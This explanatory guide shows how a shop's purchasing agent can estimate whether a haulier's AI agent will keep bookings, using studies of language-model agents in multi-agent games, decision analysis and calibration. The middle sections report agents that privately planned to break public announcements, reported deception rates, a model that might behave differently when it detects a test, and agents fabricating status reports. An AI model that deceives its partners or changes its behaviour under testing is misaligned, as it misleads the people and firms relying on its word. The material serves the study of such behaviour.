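The classes depend on how the researchers measure the group's result. In the fishing game, they record only whether the lake survives. If a player announces that it will catch no fish and then catches five, they count this as win-win as long as the lake survives, even though anyone who planned around the announcement might be worse off. The purchasing agent should classify departures from commitments by their effect on the shop. For example, the shop loses nothing if the haulier's agent promises the red lorry but sends the blue one on time.

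### Ten rounds of plans, announcements and actions

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), models chose their own announcements. Groups of five agents played versions of the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement in turn, and chose its action after seeing all the announcements. The agents then saw the results and rated one another's trustworthiness, and these ratings went into their next private plans.

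The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five used the same model.

| Game | What the players decide | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when they split the bill | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol Bar | Whether to visit a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
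| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to bear a cost that somebody must bear | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public Goods | How much to put into a shared pool | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest Link | How much effort to make when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

GPT-5.2 kept about 52% of its announcements on average across the games. A forecaster who used that average for every game would be far off in some of them, because GPT-5.2 kept 3% in the Diner's Dilemma and 85% in Weakest Link. The models' order of reliability also changes between games. Claude broke the smallest share of its announcements in four games, GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and Llama in the fishing game.

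Temptation explains part of this variation. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill. The diner pays only a fifth of the increase, so it gains 3.8 by ordering the dish, whatever the others order. In Weakest Link, five players who all choose an effort of 5 earn 5 each, and one who drops to 4 earns only 4. The Claude agents earned 5 in every round of this game, so they were all choosing maximum effort and none could have gained by breaking its announcement. Their perfect record is therefore hardly evidence of a strong m.

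The rates also changed over time. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. The rate fell because after the first round they usually announced that they would order the expensive dish, not because they had become more generous. Their average payoff stayed at about 2, which is what diners earn when they all order that dish. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's share of broken announcements rose from 10% in the first round to more than 30%.

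A partner benefits when an agent becomes honest about its plans, even if those plans are unhelpful. If the haulier's agent truthfully says on Thursday that no lorry will come, the shop can book the backup and earn 100 instead of losing 600.

Some broken announcements did no harm. When five Llama agents played the Diner's Dilemma, they usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each on average, almost the 3 that diners get when everyone orders cheaply. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. The two models broke their announcements about equally often, although only the Llama agents usually cooperated. The purchasing agent therefore can't learn directly from studies of cooperation, such as *CoopEval*, whether a model does what it says. Because the diners had only two options, an observer who noticed the Llama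 agents' habit could have predicted their orders very accurately by reversing their announcements.

### When partners understand announcements differently

Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group. When one Llama agent announced first in a group with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 in the Diner's Dilemma, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents instead, the Llama agent averaged 0.82 and the others averaged 2.37. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. The Llama agent did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

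The researchers think Llama treats announcements as a way to coordinate, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody. This explanation fits the groups with GPT-5.2 fairly well. The GPT-5.2 agents had a reported deception rate of 79%, so Llama often ordered cheaply after others falsely announced that they would too.

This explanation fits the groups with Claude less well, because the Claude agents' deception rate was only 14%. The payoffs match what the group would earn if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 52% of rounds. If so, the Claude agents had usually told Llama the truth about their orders. Llama may have lost money because of a habit that worked among other Llamas, rather than because it believed what it was told.

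The number of agents of each model mattered too. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. A rule like "Llama agents get exploited" would have been wrong in that case.

Even so, there is a real risk for the shop that the two agents will read the same words differently. If the purchasing agent writes "we'll have the load ready by noon", the haulier's agent may reserve a lorry because of it or treat it as an opening position. The purchasing agent could likewise read the haulier's "we'll be there on Friday" as a commitment or as an opening position.

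### Why the breaches looked unreflecting in one study and planned in the other

In April, the explanations for about half of the departures never mentioned the announcement. In July, agents' private plans usually described how their actions would differ from what they said. Shi and colleagues call a breach premeditated if the agent announced something different from its plan and then broke that announcement. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of breaches were premeditated.

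The two procedures gave the models different opportunities to plan. In the April study, the researchers had already written the announcement, so the model couldn't have planned to deceive anyone with it. The model only had to choose an action and briefly explain it. In July, the first prompt had the agent state which action it planned to take and then, separately, what it would say in public. Separate questions invite an agent to consider giving two different answers, and may have produced some of the planning the study recorded.

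The measures also differ. The April rating depends on what a model wrote when explaining its action, while the July measure compares an earlier plan with the announcement. An agent could plan a false announcement in the first stage and not mention it when explaining its final choice. "Premeditated" also covers the Llama agents that planned to announce the expensive dish and order the cheap one, although few people would call this plotting. Shi and colleagues point out that a private plan is also text the model generated, and may not describe the process that produced its action.

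In July, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma were premeditated. Most of the rest came from agents that announced what they actually planned to do, then did something else after hearing the other players.

The difference affects what the purchasing agent can learn by checking again. If the haulier's agent never intended to send a lorry, it may give the same false answer when asked on Thursday. If it intended to send one but then received a better offer, it might give a truthful warning.

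### How far the results apply to real agreements

The agents in both studies had instructions to maximise their own outcome. In the April games, for example, the rules ended with "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." An agent that ignores a costless announcement under this instruction is arguably doing what it was asked. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if instructed to honour its bookings. When Sajja and Zimmermann forbade unprovoked breaches or told agents that they would meet the same party again, breaches became much less common.

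The announcements were also weaker than ordinary promises, because the instructions didn't describe them as binding and nobody had accepted them, so they weren't commitments in the strict sense. Shi and colleagues argue that models which depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own as well. Vanberg's experiment is a reason to doubt this, because people kept their own promises more often than somebody else's. The models in the July study chose their own announcements, but they were different models, so the results can't show whether choosing an announcement makes a language model more likely to keep it.

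Reporting the most common of five answers also hides some uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 92.7% of scenarios, but Qwen3-30B did so in only 22.2%. If an agent with two options keeps its announcement with probability 0.7 each time, the majority of five answers will be to keep it about 84% of the time. The shop receives only one answer on Friday, so it needs the probability for a single answer, 0.7.

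OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since released newer models, so the percentages are a poor starting point for estimating how today's agents behave. The finding that a model's reliability can vary enormously with the situation is more likely to last.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) gives further, indirect support for this. In the study, pairs of small open-weight models played ten-round games with two possible actions. Without messages, agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time. When each could first send a one-sentence, non-binding message, the rate fell to 18.9%, and agents cooperated more and earned more.

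The effect varied widely between models. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B but by only 8 for Falcon 3 7B. The researchers also described the same payoffs in six different ways, such as a business or a team interaction. Switching was significantly lower with messages in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description. It was significantly higher in five, all of them in social or team settings. So non-binding messages may make an agent steadier, and therefore easier to predict from its last action. The study didn't test whether agents' actions matched their messages.

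### Estimating p for a machine partner

These results suggest that the purchasing agent should estimate p for each combination of model, task and instructions, rather than give a model a single reliability score. It should treat the temptation as part of the task. It should count promises that an agent has no means to keep, like those Tang and colleagues studied, in its estimate of ability rather than in p.

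The haulier's instructions to its agent are usually private, but the shop can ask about the ones that matter most, such as whether the agent may cancel a confirmed booking for a better price and whether it needs a person's approval to do so. Messages from other people can also act as instructions. Wei and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested would resume a cancelled promise when a bystander told them to. A partner's behaviour may therefore depend partly on who else can write to it.

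#### New versions and new instructions

If the haulier moves to a newer model or rewrites its agent's instructions, the agent's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. Even closely related models can behave very differently. In the April study, Qwen3-30B contributed exactly what it had announced in every three-player scenario of the public goods game, while the larger Qwen3-235B departed from its announcement in 83% of them.

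The agent should treat the new version as a partly new partner. One way is to multiply the old counts of kept and broken promises by a weight w between 0 and 1 before applying the beta formula:

p = (wr + 1) / (w(r + s) + 2)

Suppose the old version kept 18 promises and broke 2, so p was 19/22, or about 0.86.

| Weight on the old record | p for the new version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 |
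| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

The shop should keep relying on the haulier only if it thinks the old record should get a weight above 0.1. A small correction to the haulier's instructions might justify a weight close to 1, while an unexplained change of model might justify very little. A few small jobs would then help the shop correct its estimate, as with a new haulier.

Even with new software, the haulier still has the same lorries and drivers, would still owe the same penalty for breaking a promise, and may still want the shop's business. The agent can keep its evidence about these and give less weight only to its evidence about the software's dispositions. It should also check that the new version has received the old one's outstanding promises, since without the booking log it may have no record that it owes the shop a collection.

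When several hauliers use the same model, the shop can learn something about one firm's agent from another's, but the firms may also fail together. If an update makes the model more likely to drop bookings, the main haulier and the backup could both cancel on the same Friday. The shop's agent should therefore find out whether the backup uses the same model.

#### Whether an announcement is meant to bind

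The agent should also establish what a partner means by its message. "A lorry is coming on Friday" could be a promise, a report of the current schedule or a move in a negotiation. The shop can ask, "Is this a confirmed booking that the firm will honour even if it gets a better offer?" The two firms could also agree on fixed meanings for "provisional" and "confirmed", and have the booking system record which applies.

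An agent can earn more by distinguishing provisional messages from confirmed ones. Suppose half of the haulier's messages are provisional, with a p of 0.6, and half are confirmed, with a p of 0.9. An agent that treats them alike estimates p at 0.75, relies on all of them, and earns an average of 150. If it books the backup after provisional messages and relies only on confirmed ones, it earns 100 half the time and an average of 300 the other half, for an overall average of 200.

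A clear answer doesn't guarantee that the haulier's agent will act on it. But if no lorry comes, the answer rules out one innocent explanation and makes the next estimate more accurate.

### Reading the partner's code

The shop might in principle inspect the mechanism that will make a machine partner's decision, which it can't do with a person. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz explored this idea in his 2004 work on program equilibrium. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses.

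Consider a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which pays each player 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 3 for defecting alone. A player can submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this same program, both programs cooperate and each player earns 2. If one player submits a different text to try to earn 3, the other player's program defects and the first player earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is in equilibrium. Cooperation doesn't require a penalty, a reputation or a second round, because each program can determine what the other will do.

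This program is fragile because if one player adds a space or writes the same rule in another programming language, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. A program could instead simulate its partner and copy what it does, but if the partner does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. To avoid this, Caspar Oesterheld proposed that the program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability and simulate its partner the rest of the time. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average.

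A language model is much harder to read than either of these programs. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights rather than a written rule such as "keep the booking unless another customer offers more than 300". The purchasing agent could compare files to confirm that the haulier uses a particular model, but it still wouldn't know what that model will do on Friday. Agents that run the same model don't necessarily cooperate either. The five GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma had identical weights and all ordered the expensive dish, although nobody had told them they were playing against copies of themselves.

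Besides the weights, the purchasing agent would need the haulier's instructions to its agent, the conversation so far, the contents of that agent's memory and the tools it can use. The haulier is unlikely to share all of this with a customer. Even if it did, the shop would need proof that the haulier hadn't changed anything before Friday, and random sampling could still make the same model give different answers to the same message.

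The shop could simulate many Fridays with its own copy of the model. If the copy kept its promise in 95 of 100 trials, that would be a useful but uncertain estimate of p. The trials might omit the offer that arrives on Thursday or use the wrong instructions. The model might also behave differently if it detected the test.

Inspecting the ordinary software around the model is more promising. Suppose the haulier's dispatch program locks a lorry to each confirmed booking and rejects any reassignment that a manager hasn't approved. A programmer can read and test that rule, and an outside auditor can check that it is running. If the language model tried to send the lorry to the better-paid job, the program would block it unless a manager approved the change. The purchasing agent would still have to estimate how likely the manager is to approve a change and how likely the lorry is to break down,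 but its prediction would depend much less on what the model tends to do.

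## Deciding how far to rely on a partner, and testing the predictions

With only two options, the shop relies on the haulier when p is above 0.7 and books the backup otherwise. Often the shop can arrange something in between the two. Suppose another carrier charges 150 to hold a lorry for the shop until Friday evening, whether or not the shop uses it. If the haulier comes, the shop cancels the reservation and makes 400 − 150 = 250. If the haulier doesn't come, the reserved lorry takes the load and the shop makes 100 − 150 = −50.

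| | Haulier comes | Haulier does not come | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the promise | 400 | −600 | 1000p − 600 |
| Reserve a cancellable backup | 250 | −50 | 300p − 50 |
| Book the backup now | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Reserving is better than booking now when 300p − 50 > 100, that is, when p > 0.5. It is better than relying on the partner when 300p − 50 > 1000p − 600, that is, when p < 550/700, or about 0.79. Reserving is therefore the best of the three options when p is between 0.5 and about 0.79.

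Earlier, the agent estimated p at 0.61 for a haulier that had no record and had received a better offer. At that value, reserving is worth 133, booking the backup now is worth 100, and relying is worth 10.

The range depends on the fee. Before the fee, a reservation gains 300 over booking now if the haulier comes, and saves 700 over relying if the haulier doesn't. Reserving is therefore the best option on average only when the fee is less than both 300p and 700(1 − p). At a fee of 210 the range disappears, leaving the shop with the original two options and a threshold of 0.7. A shop that couldn't survive a loss of 600 might still reserve at a p of 0.9, because the most it can then lose is 50.

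Promise theory is a way of modelling agents that can make promises only about their own behaviour. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), a paper on the theory, describes reliance as a gamble that an agent can hedge by finding redundant sources for what it needs most. The hedge works only if the sources don't fail together. For example, booking a lorry from a second carrier doesn't help if the same snow stops both carriers.

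### Paying for information or for a better incentive

Before it chooses, the agent can try to improve its estimate. If it could find out for certain whether the haulier will come, it would book the backup only when the haulier won't. At p = 0.61 that would be worth 0.61 × 400 + 0.39 × 100 = 283 on average, which is 150 more than reserving, so no enquiry about this one load can be worth more than that difference.

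The 0.61 came from a 60% chance that the haulier is dutiful, with a p of 0.95, and a 40% chance that it is an opportunist, with a p of 0.10. If an enquiry revealed the haulier's type, the shop would rely on a dutiful haulier, which is worth 350, but book the backup, worth 100, if the haulier were an opportunist. The average is 0.6 × 350 + 0.4 × 100 = 250, so the enquiry would be worth 117.

References from other customers are less conclusive. Suppose 90% of dutiful hauliers get a good reference, but so do 50% of opportunists. A good reference raises p to 0.72, so the shop reserves, and a bad one lowers p to 0.30, so it books the backup. The average is about 149, and the reference is worth only 16. If getting a reference costs 20 in staff time, it isn't worth it for a single load, but it might be for a haulier the shop hopes to use every week.

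Information is worth nothing if it can't change the choice. If one answer would move p to 0.70 and the other to 0.55, the shop will reserve a lorry either way, so it doesn't need to make the telephone call.

When the agent already knows why p is low, it may do better to change the haulier's incentives. In the earlier calculation, a bonus of 40, payable on collection, would raise p from 0.57 to 0.95. Relying on the haulier would then be worth 0.95 × 360 − 0.05 × 600 = 312 after the shop has paid the bonus, compared with 121 for reserving without the bonus.

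The bonus would be wasted on a haulier whose lorry keeps breaking down, because the haulier would fail as often as before and collect the bonus on the Fridays when it would have come anyway. The shop should instead spend its money on a reservation, or on finding out whether the haulier has had the lorry repaired.

### Watching for a failure

After deciding to rely on the haulier, the agent can still check on the promise before Friday. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* links trust to the rate of checking, so that an agent checks a less trustworthy partner more often. The shop's payoffs lead to the same rule. Suppose a call on Thursday evening would reveal half of all failures in time for the shop to book the backup, and each failure caught saves 700. At p = 0.84 the call is worth 0.16 × 0.5 × 700 = 56, and at p = 0.95 it is worth 17.5. If the call costs 20, the agent should make it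 in the first case but not in the second. If p is so low that the agent has already booked the backup, it has no need to check.

Silence on the day is evidence too. Suppose that on Fridays when this haulier comes, it arrives by two o'clock 60% of the time. If p was 0.84 in the morning and no lorry has come by two, the agent should lower it to

(0.84 × 0.4) / (0.84 × 0.4 + 0.16) ≈ 0.68.

If the backup is still available at the old price, the agent now has a reason to call, because the answer could change what it does.

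Rackham, the museum guide robot, checked on its partners in a similar way (Clodic, Fleury and colleagues, 2006, *Rackham*). It led visitors around a mock spaceship in Toulouse that was dark, noisy and often crowded, and used a camera to track the visitor's face. If the visitor went away, Rackham stopped and asked, "Where are you?" It restarted the tour if it saw the face again or if the visitor touched its screen. Otherwise it marked the task as impossible and gave up. LAAS, the robotics laboratory that built Rackham, describes a separate step called CHECKTASK, which monitored each party's commitment to a shared task.

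During two weeks in February 2005, visitors asked the robot Rackham for 832 trips to exhibits and broke off about 20% of them. Clodic and colleagues noticed that visitors stayed interested only if the robot interacted with them throughout the trip. It had to show that it knew where they were and explain what it was doing, such as why it had stopped. Checking on a partner can therefore strengthen the partner's commitment as well as measure it, though the evidence here is an observation from running the exhibit, not a controlled comparison.

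Rackham detected that a visitor had gone, but the routine that Clodic and colleagues describe didn't identify the reason. Fernandez Castro and colleagues later proposed choosing the repair to fit the cause. The robot waits if the visitor has met a friend, and goes over to help if an obstacle is in the way. The robot also has to recognise its own failures. If a visitor shouts "Wait for me!" because the robot is moving too fast, it should apologise and slow down.

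### What to do before imposing a sanction

Suppose tracking data show at three on Friday that the haulier's lorry is heading away from the shop. The agent can respond in this order:

1. **Signal.** It reminds the haulier what the shop expects: "The load has been ready since 11.30 and we expect you by five." If the haulier has misread the booking, this may be enough.
2. **Ask for a reason.** The driver may have found the gate locked, in which case the shop is at fault and should open it.
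3. **Accept a repair or agree to a release.** The haulier might offer to come at seven or send a subcontractor. The shop should compare the offer with what it can still get elsewhere, and not with the collection it was originally due.
4. **Sanction.** If the haulier refuses to repair the breach and has no good reason, the agent claims the penalty, records a broken promise and reconsiders future bookings.

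The agent can wait until the facts are clear before imposing a penalty, because a penalty won't get Friday's load moved. It should also reward early warnings. If a haulier pays the same whether it gives notice on Thursday or fails without warning, it has no reason to warn the shop. But releases shouldn't be free, or the haulier will ask for one whenever it gets a better offer. The withdrawal fee of 300 described earlier deals with both problems.

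Even young children adjust their response to the cause of a failure. In *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2018) had pairs of three-year-olds agree to play a game together, then arranged an interruption. When the partner deliberately stopped playing properly, the other child protested and later told on her. When the partner didn't seem to know how to play, the child taught her, and when the apparatus broke, the child blamed the apparatus.

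Judging a partner's motives for leaving may be harder. In *Should I stay or should I go?*, three-year-olds reacted no differently to a partner who left a shared activity for fun than to one who left to help somebody in distress. The purchasing agent should distinguish between such motives, because a haulier that diverted its lorry to carry flood supplies is more likely to come next Friday than one that took a better-paid job.

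The agent also has to check excuses against the record. Suppose the haulier reports breakdowns on three of ten Fridays, and those were the only three Fridays when better offers were available. If breakdowns were equally likely on any Friday, the chance that all three would fall on those days would be 1 in 120. The agent should ask for repair invoices before it accepts a fourth breakdown as an excuse.

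### Calibration and the Brier score

The shop also needs to check how good the agent's predictions are. A predictor is calibrated if partners keep about 80% of the promises to which it gives a p of 0.8, about 60% of those to which it gives 0.6, and so on. To test this, the agent groups its old predictions by value and compares each group's value with the share of promises kept. Each group needs a fair number of promises, because if the true rate is 0.8, the share kept out of 25 can easily fall anywhere between 0.64 and 0.96.

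Calibration alone is a weak test, because a predictor can pass it by giving the average every time. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards a predictor for telling good bets from bad ones. It is the average of

(p − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25.

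Suppose the haulier is due on ten Fridays and gets a better offer on three of them. It comes on all seven Fridays without a better offer, but on only one of the three with one. One predictor puts the probability that it will come at 0.8 every week. Another puts it at 0.95 when there is no better offer and 0.30 when there is one.

| | Brier score, all ten | Seven untempted | Three tempted | Average payoff to the shop |
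|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 200 |
| 0.95 or 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.22 | 310 |

The first predictor gives 0.8 every time, so it is perfectly calibrated over the ten Fridays, because the haulier came on eight of them. Its overall score of (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16 also looks respectable, but on the tempted Fridays it does much worse than always predicting 0.5. With this predictor, the shop relies on the haulier every week and loses 600 twice. With the second, the shop relies on the haulier seven times, books the backup three times and earns 110 more per week.

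The agent should therefore report separate scores for tempted and untempted promises. For the Diplomacy agent that kept 99.8% of its peace contracts, a predictor that always gave a 0.998 probability of keeping the contract would score about 0.002 overall but almost 1 on the breaches.

The agent must decide which promises count as tempted before it knows the outcome, for instance by using that day's prices on the freight exchange. Otherwise it may start calling a promise tempted because the haulier broke it. Tempted promises are also rare, so one outcome can change a predictor's score on them a lot. If the haulier had missed the third tempted Friday as well, the second predictor's score on those days would have fallen from 0.22 to 0.09. The agent can combine tempted promises from many hauliers until it has a few dozen.

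Testing should cover the average payoff as well as the Brier score. An error that moves p from 0.85 to 0.95 worsens the score but doesn't reduce the shop's payoff, since the shop relies on the haulier in both cases. A smaller error, from 0.77 to 0.81, changes the shop's choice.

### Partners and tasks that are new to the predictor

A predictor may do well on familiar hauliers only because it has learned to identify them. Suppose the shop has records of 20 hauliers with ten bookings each. If the shop fits the predictor to half of each haulier's bookings and tests it on the other half, the test shows how well it does with hauliers whose bookings were used to fit it. To find out how well it would do with new hauliers, the shop has to leave several hauliers out of the fitting entirely and test the predictor on them.

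The test should also have the agent predict later bookings from earlier ones, using only the information it had on the day of each prediction. If the agent has to decide on Tuesday, letting it see Thursday's offer in the test will make its predictions look more accurate than they would be in use.

Predictors also need to be tested on new kinds of task. The Colored Trails agent PAL faced new students in its test, but they played the same game as the people in its training data, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would predict hauliers. For language model agents, a change of task can matter even more than a change of partner, as GPT-5.2's uneven record across games shows. Before the shop relies on a predictor for a new kind of booking, such as refrigerated loads, it should leave one existing kind out of the training data and measure how much worse the predictor scores on it. It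 can also hold out one version of a partner's software in the same way.

### Outcomes the agent never sees

All these tests need promises whose outcomes the agent knows, and those mostly come from partners it chose to rely on. Suppose it gives 100 bookings a p of 0.85 and relies on them, and partners keep 85. It gives another 100 a p of 0.40 and books the backup without giving those hauliers the job. Even if they would have kept 75 of the 100, the agent never finds out. Its predictions look perfectly calibrated because only the first 100 can be checked. Yet a cancellable backup would have been worth 175 on each of the second 100 bookings, and the shop got only 100.

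Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains it with lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. In medicine, doctors may confirm a diagnosis only in patients they decide to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns predicting acute heart disease, cites earlier work in which scoring a model only on patients with known outcomes gave substantially biased results.

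People make the same mistake. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the people were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Some participants learned how a person had behaved only if they had trusted that person, some learned it in every case, and some never learned it. Those who learned it in every case became less cynical than the other two groups. People find out painfully when they have trusted the wrong person, but they usually don't find out when their suspicion was misplaced.

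Selection can also make a partner look too good. Suppose a human buyer used to book the shop's transport from a haulier with two drivers who worked equally often, one who came 90% of the time and one who came 50% of the time. She phoned to find out who was driving and relied on the haulier only when it was the better driver, but she kept no record of the calls or the drivers. The log shows that the haulier came 90% of the time, but an agent that relies on it every Friday will find that it comes only 70% of the time. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains why such a log is hard to correct with statistics. The agent could adjust for the information the buyer used if she had recorded all of it, but it can't adjust for information that nobody kept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls using only the accepted cases a naive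 solution.

The agent can collect some of the missing outcomes itself. It might give one in five small loads to hauliers it would normally reject, choosing the loads at random. Each of these outcomes counts as five when the agent estimates how reliable rejected hauliers are on small loads. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* relates the problem to multi-armed bandits, a family of problems named after slot machines. In these problems, a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it, and has to give up some money on machines that look poor to find out whether they are.

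A cancellable backup makes this kind of learning cheap, because the haulier is still due on Friday and the agent sees whether it comes. At p = 0.45, reserving the backup is worth 85 and booking it now is worth 100, so the shop gives up 15 on average to see an outcome it would otherwise miss.

### Common errors and their remedies

| Error | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive trust | Tempted partners keep fewer promises than predicted, or the same loss recurs and the agent's choices don't change | Score tempted promises separately, reserve a backup, and limit what is at stake to temptations the partner has already resisted |
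| Excessive suspicion | Low-rated partners usually come when the agent tries them, or low estimates never change | Give rejected partners small loads at random, and include those outcomes in the test |
| Inability mistaken for bad faith | Failures are as common without a better offer as with one, and the partner gives warning | Ask for the reason, check it, and lower the estimate of ability instead of willingness |
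| Distrust that provokes a breach | A partner becomes less reliable after the agent adds checks, penalties or a visible backup | Explain the checks, apply them to every partner, and see what happens when some are removed |

The Llama agent that kept earning less than its partners for ten rounds of the Diner's Dilemma showed the second sign of excessive trust, whether or not it believed their announcements. As a simple alarm, the agent should stop and estimate p again if the shop's average payoff from a partner stays well below the predicted value for several bookings.

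Inability is especially easy to misread in a machine. Reid and colleagues note that language model agents sometimes fabricate answers, lose track of a task in a long exchange, react to small changes in wording and misstate how confident they are. If the haulier's agent reports that a driver has set off when nobody has assigned one, it may have made up a plausible answer without intending to deceive the shop. The purchasing agent can ask again in a new conversation, giving the booking number. If failures become more common as conversations get longer, but not as rival jobs pay more, shorter messages will help more than a larger penalty. Asking the haulier's agent how sure it is will help much less, because it may misstate its confidence.

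The last error in the table can produce evidence that seems to support it. In *Distrust*, Falk and Kosfeld studied a game in which a principal could require a minimum level of performance before an agent, here a person, chose how much to do. Distrusting the person in this way reduced their motivation to perform well, and most principals chose not to impose the minimum. Suppose a haulier would come with probability 0.84 if the shop relied on it, and that relying on it is worth 240 to the shop. The shop's agent underestimates this probability, reserves a backup and tells the haulier, which lowers p to 0.70. The shop now earns 160, and from the log the haulier appears never to have been very reliable.

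To notice this, the agent has to log what it told the partner as well as what the partner did. It can then compare Fridays when the haulier knew about a backup with Fridays when it didn't, preferably after choosing at random when to mention one. The agent needn't volunteer that it has reserved another lorry, but it should tell the truth if the haulier asks, because the haulier is estimating how far it can rely on the shop.
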